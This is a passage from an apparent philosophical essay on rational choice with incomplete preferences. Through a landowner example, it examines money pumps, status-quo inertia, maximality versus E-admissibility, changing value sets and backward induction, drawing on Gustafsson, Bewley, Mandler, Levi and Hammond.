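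Gustafsson thinks the mistake is the first swap. He assumes that if a series of choices violates a requirement of rationality, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational. The second swap can't be irrational, because once the large plot is gone, only the marsh and the small plot matter. He also assumes that the rationality of a choice does not depend on what the agent will do later. On these assumptions, giving up the large plot is irrational even if she then keeps the marsh.

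The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a counterexample that closely resembles a value set, in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. Each ranking supports one of the swaps, but both rank the final result below the starting point. Rabinowicz holds that the series is irrational even though neither swap is. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the series that rules out no particular choice never guides the agent away from completing the series.

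His conclusion seems harsh if the landowner is certain that she would keep the marsh. Under v₂ the marsh is worth 3 more than the large plot, yet she would have to refuse it because of a later swap she does not intend to make. Gustafsson answers that he assumes nothing about what she expects to do.

The precaution he recommends stops the two-swap pump, but he shows that it leads to another pump, which is forcing. Suppose the landowner owns A+ and receives up to four offers for it, in this order: A, then A− (worth 3 and 0), then B, then B− (worth 0 and 4). The offers end as soon as she accepts one. We can work out what she will do by starting from the last offer:

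- Her functions disagree about A+ and B−, so at the last offer she might end up with either.
- Refusing B therefore risks B−, which is worse than B under both functions, and the most she could gain is A+, which is not better than B under both. As a precaution, she would accept B.
- The second offer is then really a choice between A− and B. Her functions disagree about these, so she might end up with either.
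- Refusing A at the start therefore risks A−, and neither possible result is better than A under both functions. As a precaution, she accepts A.

The agent has given up A+ for A, although she could have kept A+ by refusing every offer. Gustafsson uses this money pump to argue that rational preferences must be complete. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions, one of which is crucial and likely false.

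The forcing pump also depends on the landowner not knowing how she will choose when her functions disagree. Under the default rule, she knows she will always keep what she has. She would refuse all four offers and keep A+.

### Inertia

Economists have studied a rule similar to the default rule, which they call *inertia*. Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), which circulated as a discussion paper in 1986, builds on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. In Bewley's model, an agent who faces uncertainty has a set of probability distributions, and she prefers one gamble to another only when its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Under the inertia assumption, she leaves her status quo only for an option she prefers to it. Bewley writes that without this assumption, choices between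 incomparable options would be arbitrary.

Bewley thinks inertia may explain why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. Two people with this inertia will bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it is higher than the other's highest.

He claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it, and he offers three versions of it. The first concerns options that the agent had given no chance of appearing, and the status quo is whatever she was planning before they appeared. In the second, she starts by choosing an undominated program for her whole life, one that uses new options only if every program that ignored them would be dominated. In the third, she makes approximate plans as she goes along and abandons them only when she judges this necessary for an improvement.

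Under the second version, the landowner would not have lost out on the meadow, because refusing both offers is a dominated program and so she could not have chosen it. But this version requires her to choose a whole program in advance, whereas the default rule applies to each offer separately. Bewley says all three versions prevent money pumps, by which he means cycles of choices that cost the agent a little money each time around.

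### What keeping the status quo guarantees

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, reviews evidence that people tend to keep what they have. Behavioral economists usually explain this by assuming that people's preferences change with their possessions, which means treating the same person with different possessions as several agents. Mandler objects that we then can't judge whether a person's decisions make her better or worse off. He proposes instead that her preferences stay the same but are incomplete. The landowner fits this description. Under the default rule she won't give up the large plot for the marsh, and if she had started with the marsh she wouldn't give it up for the large plot, but v₁ and v₂ are the same in both cases.

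Her choices can still look irrational. She won't exchange A for B, or B for A+, but she will exchange A for A+. Someone who inferred her preferences directly from these choices would conclude that she prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, which is a cycle.

*Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) and *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler, 2025) defend agents who choose in this way. The later work distinguishes preferences as judgments about welfare, which may be incomplete, from preferences as choices, which may be intransitive. In either case, agents can avoid harm by keeping what they have until they are offered something unambiguously better.

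For a value set, this protection can be proved if the landowner's functions don't change, each swap replaces everything she has, and doing nothing means keeping what she has. Every swap she accepts then improves her position under every function, so each function ranks what she has now at least as high as anything she had before. No series of offers can take her from A+ to A, even if she doesn't see the later offers coming.

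If every offer is available to her whatever she has done before, she also never refuses an offer that is better under every function than what she ends up with. When she refuses an offer, at least one function ranks it no higher than what she has at the time, and she never later moves to anything that function ranks lower.

### Gains that the default rule gives up

The second guarantee fails when the landowner can get one offer only by first accepting another. Suppose she starts with the small plot (A). The trust offers her the marsh for it, and the farmer will give her the large plot (A+), but only in exchange for the marsh. Two swaps would take her from A to A+, and both functions favor the swaps taken together. But v₁ ranks the marsh below the small plot, so she refuses the first swap. Planning ahead doesn't help, because she knows that once she had the marsh, v₂ would make her refuse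 to trade it for the large plot.

A comment on the LessWrong post *Why Not Subagents* makes this point about a "myopic veto rule", which is essentially the default rule. The comment accepts that the rule leads to dominated strategies in such cases, but blames the rule and not incomplete preferences in general. The meadow has the same structure, because the landowner can have both projects only if she agrees to the clinic first.

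Maximality permits her to make both swaps and reach A+, but also to keep the small plot or stop at the marsh. The default rule stops an owner of A+ from falling to A, but also stops an owner of A from reaching A+. The rule is therefore more useful when people want to exploit her than when good outcomes often require an intermediate step that one of her value functions ranks as worse.

### The order of offers

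Even when the default rule avoids dominated results, the result can depend on the order of the offers. Suppose the landowner has a bare field, worth 0 under both functions, with room for one project. A pond would be worth 1 under v₁ and 3 under v₂. A playground would be worth 3 under v₁ and 1 under v₂. Both functions rank each project above the bare field, so she accepts whichever is offered first. She then refuses to replace it, because one function ranks the other project lower. Her value set gives her no reason to favor either project.

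An early offer can also prevent her from accepting either project. If someone first proposes an allotment worth 1.5 under both functions, she accepts. She then turns down the pond because of v₁ and the playground because of v₂. Like leaving the pasture alone in the first example, the allotment is unendorsed, and a coin toss between the pond and the playground would be better under both functions. A neighbor who disliked ponds and playgrounds could block both by proposing the allotment first.

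### The weight of the default

The default can outweigh very large differences in value, even if it only settles questions that the value set leaves open, as a coin toss would. If the landowner already has the pond, she will refuse to replace it with a hospital worth 100 under v₁ and 2.9 under v₂, because a loss of 0.1 under v₂ blocks a gain of 99 under v₁. If the hospital had come first, she would have kept it, yet neither function gives any importance to which project came first.

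Bewley raises a similar difficulty. He asks what the status quo would be in a lifetime decision tree, and why the agent should choose only programs she prefers to it, when choosing an incomparable one would be equally rational. He answers that inertia is an extra assumption. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, calls keeping the status quo a heuristic that rational agents will reasonably use when options are incommensurate. As part of a theory of "rational arbitrariness", *Choices without preferences* (2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain both this habit and the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value something more once they own it.

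A heuristic may be worth following even if there is nothing special about its starting point. There may also be good reasons to keep the pond, such as neighbors who rely on it or the difficulty of restoring it once drained. If v₁ and v₂ already account for these reasons, the default gives them extra weight. If they don't, the landowner could revise her functions to include them. Otherwise, whoever decides what counts as doing nothing, or which offer reaches her first, may in effect be choosing between health and wildlife for her.

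## When the value functions agree on every step

The landowner's losses so far have all come from choices on which her value functions disagreed. If she moves only when they all agree, whether she is safe depends on what counts as a bad result and on whether her value set stays the same.

### What agreement guarantees

Suppose an agent's value set V does not change as she goes through a series of outcomes x₀, x₁, ..., xₙ, and she leaves each one only because there is a shared verdict for the next. Then every function in V ranks xₙ above x₀. To prove this, take any function v in V. Each step followed a shared verdict, so v(x₀) < v(x₁), v(x₁) < v(x₂), and so on up to v(xₙ). Since these values are numbers, v(x₀) < v(xₙ).

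The agent therefore never returns to an outcome she has left, and never reaches one that any of her functions ranks below it. The proof covers any finite number of steps, but not an infinite number, as in the Satan's Apple puzzle.

The guarantee extends to gambles if the functions all use the same probabilities. The expected gain from a series is the sum of the expected gains from its steps, so if every step raises the expected value under each function, the whole series does too, though she may still be unlucky.

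She also has to compare each new outcome with everything she already has. Suppose one pond would improve a field by 2 under both functions, but two ponds would flood the house and leave her 3 worse off than with none. If she judges the second pond as though the field were still empty, both functions favor it, and she floods the house. If she compares two ponds with one, both functions favor stopping at one.

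*Why Subagents?*, a LessWrong post, connects this kind of agreement with preferences without cycles. It describes an agent who wouldn't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, but would trade either for a pizza with both toppings. No single utility function describes her, but a committee of two does if one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and neither will accept a change for the worse.

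According to the post, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, and it needs only finitely many members if there are finitely many outcomes. One such committee has a member for every complete ranking that fits the agent's preferences. If she prefers B to A, every ranking puts B above A. If she has no preference between them, some rankings put A higher and others put B higher, so the rankings agree on exactly the preferences she has. The post leaves open whether a similar result holds under uncertainty, which matters once the argument involves coin tosses.

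### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose the landowner's wet pasture has broken fences and is worth 3 under both v₁ (health) and v₂ (wildlife). She repairs the fences, which raises the pasture's value to 4 under both. She then has the same two alternatives as before, the clinic (10 and 0) and the restored wetland (0 and 10). Under the default rule she declines both and keeps the repaired pasture.

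Her only change was an improvement under both functions, yet it left her with the pasture, the same poor compromise as in the first example. A coin toss between the clinic and the wetland would be better under both functions, and no weighting of the functions ranks the pasture first. If v₁ has weight w and v₂ has weight 1 − w, the clinic is worth 10w and the wetland 10(1 − w), so one of them is always worth at least 5, and the pasture is always worth less than that.

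Repairing the fences was not a mistake, because she would have declined both offers even if the fences had still been broken. The guarantee covers only how her final outcome compares with what she had before, not with what she declined.

Walley's theorem connects two facts about the pasture, that it loses to a lottery and that no weighting ranks it first. Schervish and colleagues add that the better lottery can be made up entirely of options that rank first under some value function in the set. They also construct a set with part of its boundary missing, for which no such lottery exists. This can't happen with a finite list of value functions together with all their weighted averages, because that set contains its whole boundary.

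The argument from coin tosses works only if the numbers measure more than the order of the outcomes. If we replace every number by its square root, both functions still rank the three outcomes in the same order. But the pasture is now worth 2 and the toss only about 1.6, so keeping the pasture is better according to both functions. The landowner therefore can't decide whether to toss a coin from a ranking of the outcomes alone. Her accounts of value must also determine how large a chance of the clinic would be worth giving up the pasture for.

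### The dispute over compromises

Levi (2006) discusses a compromise with the same structure in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*. Tony and George must make a joint decision about the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second, and leaving at once last. Tony ranks them in the opposite order. They value the possible consequences alike but disagree about the probabilities.

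Levi puts each man's best option at 1 and his worst at 0. If the phased withdrawal is below 0.5 for both men, it is "second worst", and no weighted average of their expected utilities ranks it first. E-admissibility then forbids it and permits either extreme. If it is worth at least 0.5 to both, it is "second best". The equally weighted average then ranks it first or joint first, and Levi permits all three options. The landowner's pasture is at 0.4 on both scales, so Levi would forbid it if all three of her options were available. If it were worth 9 under each function, he would permit it.

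An intermediate option is E-admissible if and only if its two values add up to at least 1. Levi claims that it fails E-admissibility if and only if it is second worst, but a lopsided compromise can also fail. Suppose the withdrawal is worth 0.6 to George and 0.1 to Tony. It is above the halfway mark for George, yet no weighted average ranks it first, and both men would do better with a lottery that gives a 65% chance of staying and a 35% chance of leaving. The condition doesn't require a common scale, because multiplying all of one function's numbers by a thousand changes which weightings rank the compromise first, but not whether any do.

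Levi permits good compromises only because he includes the weighted averages in the set. He argues that people who suspend judgment between two incompatible factual claims need to consider only those two. But he holds that judgments of probability and value are neither true nor false, so people who suspend judgment between two of them have no reason to rule out the ones in between. He thinks keeping an open mind requires including every average.

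This reasoning fits some value sets better than others. If exactly one of the landowner's idealized selves has authority and she doesn't know which, then v₁ and v₂ are much like rival factual claims, and a half-and-half mixture may not be a candidate. But if she cares about both health and wildlife and hasn't decided how to balance them, the mixtures are obvious candidates. Levi had the second situation in mind in *Hard Choices*, where he argues that people often have to act before they have balanced their values, and that a rational act need only be admissible, not optimal.

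In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2010) also permit only options that maximize expected utility for some probability-utility pair in a fixed set. Levi reports that their rule does not always admit a second-best compromise, because the set need not contain the averages. The rules therefore treat a poor compromise and a good one as follows, when one alternative is worth 10 and 0 on the two value functions and the other is worth 0 and 10.

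| Rule | Compromise worth 4 and 4 | Compromise worth 9 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality, no lotteries available | permits | permits |
| Maximality, lotteries available | forbids | permits |
| E-admissibility, only v₁ and v₂ in the set | forbids | forbids |
| E-admissibility, averages included | forbids | permits |

Forbidding the compromise worth 9 and 9 seems too strict, and the problem is worse with the landowner's two offers for her meadow. Accepting both was the only plan that both functions ranked above doing nothing, although neither ranked it first. If she applied E-admissibility to whole plans with only v₁ and v₂ in her set, she would have to choose the clinic alone or the marsh alone, each of which is worse than the untouched meadow under one of her functions. With equal weights, accepting both ranks first. So a plan is not defective merely because none of the original functions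 ranks it first, though the objection is more serious if no weighting of them does.

Supporters of maximality would permit even the poor compromise. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) traces the rule to work by Aumann in 1962 and names Walley as its advocate. Levi thinks the rule relaxes the standards of rational choice too far, because it permits a compromise whether that option is second best or second worst.

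Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, prefers maximality and points out that E-admissibility violates union consistency. Under this principle, if a diner may choose steak over fish and may choose steak over chicken, she may also choose steak when all three are on the menu. E-admissibility permitted the landowner to choose pasture in each pairwise choice, but not when all the options were available. Levi accepts this consequence and concludes that what is permitted depends very strongly on which options are available.

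Bradley also doubts that lotteries should matter when nobody offers them. If the landowner can choose only among the clinic, the wetland and the pasture, it is odd to reject the pasture because a fourth option would be better. This objection is fair if she can't use a lottery, but she can usually toss a coin. If she can also commit herself to the result, she has an option that is better under both functions, and it is hard to see why she should keep the pasture.

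Bradley does not claim that maximality picks out good choices. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and one bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny sum whatever happens. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit the second bet because it is better if the coin always lands heads or always lands tails, even though it is far worse for most biases in between. He concludes that we should use maximality to reject bad options without treating every remaining option as reasonable.

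In a series of choices, it often makes no difference which of the two rules the landowner follows. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, notes that they coincide when there are only two options. If the value functions don't all rank the alternative above an option, at least one of them ranks that option first or joint first. A landowner who answers one offer at a time, comparing it only with what she has, always faces two options. E-admissibility permits her to decline the clinic because of v₂ and then decline the wetland because of v₁. She may therefore end up with the compromise, which the rule would have forbidden if the offers had arrived together. To avoid this, she would have to apply the rule to whole plans.

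### Removing and adding value functions

So far the value set has stayed the same, but it might shrink as the landowner rules out accounts of her values, grow as she thinks of new ones, or change completely.

If v(A) > v(B) for every v in the set, the same is true for every v that remains after some are removed. The guarantee therefore still holds when the set shrinks, since every function left at the end was in the set at every step. If Greenie, Horne's environmentalist, finally gives authority to one of her ideal selves, every change she had already made by unanimous agreement will count as an improvement under that self's value function.

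The function that remains after she drops another need not support her past refusals. The landowner declined the clinic because v₂ ranked it below the pasture. If she later drops v₂, her only remaining function assigns 4 to the pasture she has and 10 to the clinic she turned down. She can accept the clinic if it is still on offer, but otherwise she has lost it. Removing functions can therefore make an agent's past refusals look like losses, though not its past changes.

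Adding a value function to her set can leave the agent with a change that she would no longer make and cannot undo. Suppose her set contains only v₁, and she trades an orchard for a woodland because v₁ ranks the woodland higher. She then comes to think that village traditions may matter for their own sake, and adds a function, v₃, that ranks the orchard higher. Because v₁ and v₃ disagree about which is better, under the default rule she would not make the trade today and cannot reverse it.

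An agent may also have to add functions because an apparent agreement depends on conflicting forecasts. Suppose someone proposes flooding a hollow on the agent's land. If reeds grow there, they will shelter both mosquitoes and birds, an outcome worth −2 under v₁ and 2 under v₂. If they don't, villagers will swim there and disturb the birds, an outcome worth 2 under v₁ and −2 under v₂. One adviser uses v₁ and thinks reeds have a 20% chance of growing. Another uses v₂ and puts the chance at 80%. Each calculates an expected value of 1.2, so both recommend flooding the hollow.

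The two value functions agree only because each is paired with a different forecast. Whatever probability the landowner gives to reeds, flooding loses under one function exactly as much as it gains under the other. When people differ about both probabilities and values, Levi recommends considering every combination of the two. Here that adds v₁ with an 80% chance of reeds and v₂ with a 20% chance. Flooding the hollow has an expected value of −1.2 under each of these, so the combinations do not all favor it. Without this check, an agent that collects both forecasts and values from several advisers could follow a unanimous recommendation that no single forecast supports.

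The proof of the guarantee also shows how much an agent's set of value functions can change without letting her go in a circle. The proof applies to each function separately, so any function that stays in the set throughout the series ranks the end above the start, whatever happens to the others. If even one function stays throughout, she therefore cannot return to her starting point by unanimous steps.

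### Replacing the whole set

Replacing v₁ with v₃ removes this protection. Suppose the landowner starts with the orchard and has only v₁ in her value set. She can trade the orchard for the woodland for free, but she must pay a fee to trade back.

| Holding | v₁ (health), before the change | v₃ (tradition), after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The orchard | 0 | 1 |
| The orchard, less the fee | −0.1 | 0.9 |
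| The woodland | 1 | 0 |

She trades the orchard for the woodland, which raises her value under v₁ from 0 to 1. After v₃ replaces v₁, she pays the fee to trade back, which raises her value under v₃ from 0 to 0.9. She now has the orchard less the fee, which is worse under both v₁ and v₃ than the orchard she started with. Its value is −0.1 instead of 0 under v₁, and 0.9 instead of 1 under v₃.

Every value function in her set ranked the new holding above the old one each time she traded. This agreement was trivial because her set had only one member each time, but the same thing happens with larger sets if all the early functions rank these holdings as v₁ does and all the later ones rank them as v₃ does. The default rule protected her when she owned a large building plot and might have traded it for a marsh and then a smaller plot. It doesn't protect her here, because no function in her set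 at the time of either trade ranks the new holding below the old one. She would pay any fee worth less than 1 under v₃ to get the orchard back, and if her values kept changing back and forth, she could keep paying such fees.

A gradual replacement has the same result. Suppose she first adds v₃ and later drops v₁. While both functions are in the set, they disagree about trading back, so she keeps the woodland. Once v₁ is gone, she pays to recover the orchard. If she had only added v₃, she would still have the woodland, and if she had only removed functions, the guarantee would still hold for every function that remained. Adding and then removing changes her values completely, even though each revision keeps at least one function from the previous set.

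Horne's view that people may choose which ideal self to follow is therefore risky if they may choose again later. Greenie could buy land for a nature reserve while she follows the conservationist, sell it to finance sabotage while she follows the eco-terrorist, and buy it back at a higher price after changing her mind again.

The fee is not always wasted. The table shows only the value of what the landowner has at the end, but she also had the use of the woodland for a time. If v₁ assigns more than 0.1 to several years of healthy walks, it ranks the whole history above keeping the orchard throughout, and she has paid for a temporary exchange. The loss is clearest if the trades come so close together that she has no time to benefit from the woodland.

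Another reply is that she has not returned to the same place. *Why Subagents?* considers someone who prefers New York to Boston if he came from Washington, and Boston to New York if he came from Philadelphia. The post treats "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as two states that differ in some hidden respect. Its main example is a financial market, where the hidden distribution of wealth among the traders affects what the market does next. A sequel, *Why Not Subagents*, repeats the claim that a market of utility-maximizing traders can't be exploited, although the market itself does not maximize any utility function.

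We could likewise treat "the orchard, owned by someone with v₁" and "the orchard, owned by someone with v₃" as different outcomes, so that the landowner's path contains no circle. But this redescription would remove the circle from any series of choices in which values change, however much the agent paid along the way. It describes the landowner's behavior accurately but gives her no reason to be content with it, because both functions still rank the orchard without the fee above the orchard with it.

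### Values that follow what the agent has

Economists face a similar problem when people's tastes depend on what they consume. Von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, imagines someone who makes a series of changes, each an improvement by her tastes at the time, and finds herself back where she began. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he compares changing tastes to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it measures. He thinks the rod may still be useful if we know how it changes.

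On his account, the direction of change is what matters. Preferences are *adaptive* if having something makes people value it more highly compared with the alternatives. So if someone used to the orchard would prefer the woodland, someone used to the woodland must prefer it too. Preferences are *anti-adaptive* if giving something up makes it more attractive. The landowner's preferences are anti-adaptive if owning the woodland is what makes her miss the orchard.

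With only two holdings, adaptive preferences rule out a circle because if she favors the woodland while she has the orchard, she will still favor the woodland once she has it, and so won't trade back. Von Weizsäcker proves a more general result for a consumer who chooses among bundles of goods. If her preferences are adaptive and meet conditions he calls continuity, non-satiation and regularity, no series of improvements returns to its starting point. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014) states both this result and its converse, that preferences are adaptive if no series of improvements forms a circle.

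The result does not hold for a few separate holdings. Suppose the landowner can also own a vineyard, and her values depend on which of the three holdings she is used to. These numbers are invented.

| Holding | Values when used to the orchard | Values when used to the woodland | Values when used to the vineyard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchard | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The woodland | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The vineyard | 0 | 2 | 1 |

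She trades the orchard for the woodland, the woodland for the vineyard, and the vineyard for the orchard. Before each trade, she values what she has at 1 and what she is offered at 2. Afterward, she values the new holding at 1 and the old one at 0. Her preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, because she still prefers the new holding after each trade. Yet she ends up back at the orchard, less any fees. So she can't rule out going in a circle by checking that she is still pleased with each trade after making it.

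Adaptive preferences can also lead to a bad outcome without leading in a circle. After Carlsmith's altruist reads the novel that makes her an egoist, she prefers her new outlook and won't go back, but by her old values the result is a disaster. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know that their preferences will change along the way. This is plausible for someone whose tastes change as her income rises, but much less so for the altruist, who could reasonably refuse to read the novel because of what it would make her want.

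The altruist could protect herself by keeping her present value function in the set as she adds others. Then no series of unanimous steps could take her to a state that her present function ranks below her starting point. But if that function is mistaken, it will keep blocking changes even after she has found better reasons to make them. Each additional function she refuses to drop will also leave her with fewer steps on which all her functions agree.

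## Predicting one's own later choices

Carlsmith's altruist refuses to read the novel because she predicts what it would make her want. An agent whose values stay the same can also predict her later choices. When the clinic asks about the meadow, the landowner can work out, or at least estimate, how she will answer the trust. This foresight is enough to make a series of choices consistent if the agent has one value function, but if she has several, it may not help and can even lead her to give up something that all of them favor.

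### Reasoning backward without a complete ranking

*Backward induction* starts with the last choice in a decision tree. An agent with one value function finds the best option there, replaces the choice with that option's value, and repeats this for each earlier choice until she reaches the first. An agent with a value set may be left with several options at the last choice and no single number that can represent them.

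Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, deal with this by keeping every partial plan the agent's rule permits. At each node the agent discards the plans her rule forbids, combines the rest with her options at the previous node, and applies the rule again. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, use almost the same procedure and mention a similar idea by de Cooman and Troffaes for dynamic programming, a standard way of solving long decision problems in stages. These works mostly concern uncertain probabilities, but the procedure needs only a rule that separates permitted options from forbidden ones.

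An agent that predicts its own later choices can save a lot of work by discarding plans along the way. Twenty yes-or-no offers in a row produce more than a million plans. In an example about drilling for oil, Huntley and Troffaes never have to compare more than three of the tree's ten plans at a time. Only one plan survives, which is to drill without testing the site, even though the probabilities are imprecise. The more the agent's value functions disagree, the fewer plans it can discard and the less work it saves.

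Suppose the landowner applies this procedure to the meadow, using maximality. If she has accepted the clinic, she will choose between the clinic alone (12.5 under v₁ and −5 under v₂) and both projects (5 and 5). Her functions disagree about which is better, so she rules out neither. If she has refused the clinic, she likewise rules out neither the marsh alone (−7.5 and 10) nor the untouched meadow (0 and 0). She therefore considers all four plans when deciding on the clinic's offer, and she rules out refusing both projects because accepting both is better under each function.

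That leaves three acceptable plans, but she can still end up with the discarded one. If she chooses the marsh alone and refuses the clinic, her only options when the trust makes its offer will be the marsh and the untouched meadow. Maximality then permits her to refuse again.

Under the default rule, she faces no such uncertainty, because she will refuse the trust whatever she has told the clinic. She therefore rules out accepting both at the last node, before she can compare it with accepting neither. The default rule would have permitted her to accept both if she had applied it once, to whole plans. Kikuti and colleagues call it *incoherent choice* when an agent eliminates an option at a later node that she might have selected from the standpoint of the start. They use *inconsistent choice* to mean selecting a plan and then departing from it.

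A naive follower of the default rule chooses inconsistently here. She sees that accepting both offers beats refusing both, so she accepts the clinic first. When the trust asks, she refuses, because v₁ ranks the clinic alone above both projects. She ends up with 12.5 under v₁ and −5 under v₂, which is the best plan according to v₁. With foresight she would have had neither project, which is dominated by accepting both. So foresight can replace an endorsed plan with a dominated one. But the naive landowner also leaves herself worse off under v₂ than if she had done nothing, which the default rule is supposed to prevent.

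### What she must believe about herself

Under maximality, whether the landowner may refuse the clinic depends on how she expects to answer the trust. Let r be the probability that she will accept the marsh after accepting the clinic, and s the probability that she will accept it after refusing the clinic. Under v₂, the expected value of accepting the clinic is −5 + 10r and that of refusing it is 10s, so accepting is better if r − s is greater than 0.5. Under v₁, accepting is always better, because the clinic adds 12.5 and the marsh subtracts only 7.5.

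Maximality thus requires her to accept the clinic if she believes that her probability of later accepting the marsh is more than 50 percentage points higher if she accepts the clinic than if she refuses it. She would then avoid the dominated result, whatever she told the trust. Someone who tends to make up for losses to one value caused by acting on another might reasonably believe this about herself. But the belief would have to come from a habit of that kind, because maximality leaves her equally free to refuse the trust whether or not she accepted the clinic.

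The landowner may have no basis for estimating r or s. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, report Seidenfeld's proposal for such cases, which is that an agent treat her later choice as a chance event about which she is completely ignorant. Only the options that her rule will permit count as possible results. The landowner would then have to consider every value of r and s from 0 to 1, including the case where she will refuse the marsh only if she has accepted the clinic. Accepting the clinic then looks terrible under v₂, so she may refuse it. Assuming complete ignorance accurately reflects what she knows, but it leaves her as exposed to Elga's problem as before.

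### Leaving before the offers arrive

Suppose that before the clinic asks, the parish council offers the landowner a small grant to keep the meadow as it is. If she takes it, she must turn down both projects. The grant would be worth 1 under both v₁ and v₂.

If she follows the default rule and looks ahead, she predicts that without the grant she will refuse both the clinic and the trust and end up with 0 under each function. Both functions rank the grant above that, so she takes it. Yet she could have accepted both projects and ended up with 5 under each function, so taking the grant is a dominated plan.

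Earlier, she lost out on the meadow by refusing offers on which her functions disagreed. Here they agree on the step she takes, and it still gives her a dominated result. This doesn't contradict the guarantee that unanimous steps improve her position under every function. Given how she will behave later, the grant is better than what she would otherwise get, so she is right to take it. But under each function she compares the grant only with the outcome of her predicted refusals, not with the best plan in the tree.

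Because she foresees her later choices and expects to gain nothing, she would also give up both projects for a grant worth only 0.01 under each function. A neighbor who wanted to stop the projects could do so without compensating her for their loss.

Under maximality, her choice about the grant again depends on what she predicts she will do later. Suppose she expects to accept each project with probability p, whatever she does about the other. Each function's values for the two projects add up to 5, so declining the grant has an expected value of 5p under both functions. She must take the grant if p is below 0.2 and decline it if p is above 0.2. A landowner who tosses a fair coin whenever her functions disagree expects 2.5 from declining under each function, so she declines, even though she has a one in four chance of ending up with neither project.

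If she knows nothing about what she will choose later, declining the grant might bring 0 under both functions or 5 under both. Neither option is then better in every case, so maximality permits her to take the grant. Maximality would forbid taking the grant if she applied it to whole plans at the start, because accepting both projects is better under each function.

### Hammond's argument for a complete ranking

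An agent with a complete ranking of outcomes can avoid these difficulties. Hammond (1988) argues in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* that only such an agent can fully avoid them. He considers rules of behavior that cover every decision tree and places two requirements on them.

- *Consistency in subtrees:* what an agent may do from a given node onward doesn't depend on the larger tree that contains it.
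- *Consequentialism:* the outcomes an agent may end up with depend only on which outcomes are available, not on how the tree arranges them.

Hammond concludes that behavior that meets both requirements reveals a preference ordering. The agent must be able to compare any two options, though she may rank some as equal. Her ordering must also satisfy the independence axiom and a version of the sure-thing principle, both of which concern preferences between gambles. If her behavior is also continuous, she must maximize expected utility.

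The example of the building plots and the marsh shows why a value set can't meet both requirements. If the landowner chooses among all three options at once, maximality rules out only the small plot, because both value functions rank the large plot higher.

Now suppose she must first either keep the large plot or give it up, and if she gives it up, she then chooses between the marsh and the small plot. Consistency implies that she may do at this later node whatever she could do if she had only ever been offered those two holdings, and maximality permits either. She may reach the node, because giving up the large plot for the marsh is an acceptable plan, so she may end up with the small plot. But consequentialism implies that she may not end up with it, because the same three holdings are available as when she chose among them all at once. Maximality therefore fails, and so does E-admissibility,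 because it permits the same options at each stage here.

This conflict doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If two functions strictly disagree about two options, they will also disagree when one option is replaced by a worse version, provided the difference is small enough. The two original options and the worse version then form the same pattern as the plots and the marsh.

Hammond's argument gives the landowner a reason to adopt a complete ranking only if she accepts both consistency and consequentialism. She could reject consistency and let the large plot she gave up affect what she does next, as a resolute chooser would. Or she could reject consequentialism and accept that her result depends partly on the shape of the decision tree. A sophisticated chooser does the latter, and the council's grant shows how bad the result can be. Under the default rule, she takes the grant only because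 the two projects come as separate offers.

### Ordering or independence

Some decision theorists keep a complete ranking but give up independence. According to the independence axiom, if an agent prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives her A or C to one that gives her B or C with the same probabilities. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, starts from the familiar argument for dropping the axiom because it conflicts with the choices many people make in the Allais and Ellsberg problems, two standard puzzles about gambling. According to an *Editors note* in the same journal, he would give up ordering instead, because agents who give up independence fall into a kind of sequential incoherence.

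The landowner has made the choice he recommends, since her preferences satisfy independence but she lacks an ordering. Independence holds for the verdicts her value functions share. If A is replaced with a 30% chance of A and B with a 30% chance of B, with C otherwise in both cases, the gap between the two options is multiplied by 0.3 under every function, which never changes its direction.

Kikuti and colleagues give an example of how dropping independence can cause trouble. Their agent ranks gambles by a formula that distorts probabilities, so her ranking is complete but violates independence. At the start she can stop, which she values at 1,000, or continue and perhaps reach a second choice between two actions. She values continuing at about 1,125 if she would then choose the first action, and at about 924 if she would choose the second. But if she reaches that choice, she values the first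 action at about 2,494 and the second at 3,000, so she prefers the second. A naive agent continues, changes her mind, and carries out the plan she originally ranked last. A sophisticated agent predicts this and stops. Only a resolute agent carries out the plan she originally ranked first.

So a complete ranking doesn't guarantee that an agent's choices will be consistent over time. Dropping ordering could still be harmful, though. The agent in this example departs from her original plan because she strictly prefers to, whereas the landowner departs from hers only because maximality permits it.

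### Which properties survive

Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, define when a rule's answers at a node do not depend on the larger tree. An agent can apply a rule to all her plans at the start and then see what the permitted plans prescribe from some later node onward. She can also apply the rule to only the part of the tree that begins at that node. The rule is *subtree perfect* if both methods always give the same result at every node that a permitted plan reaches.

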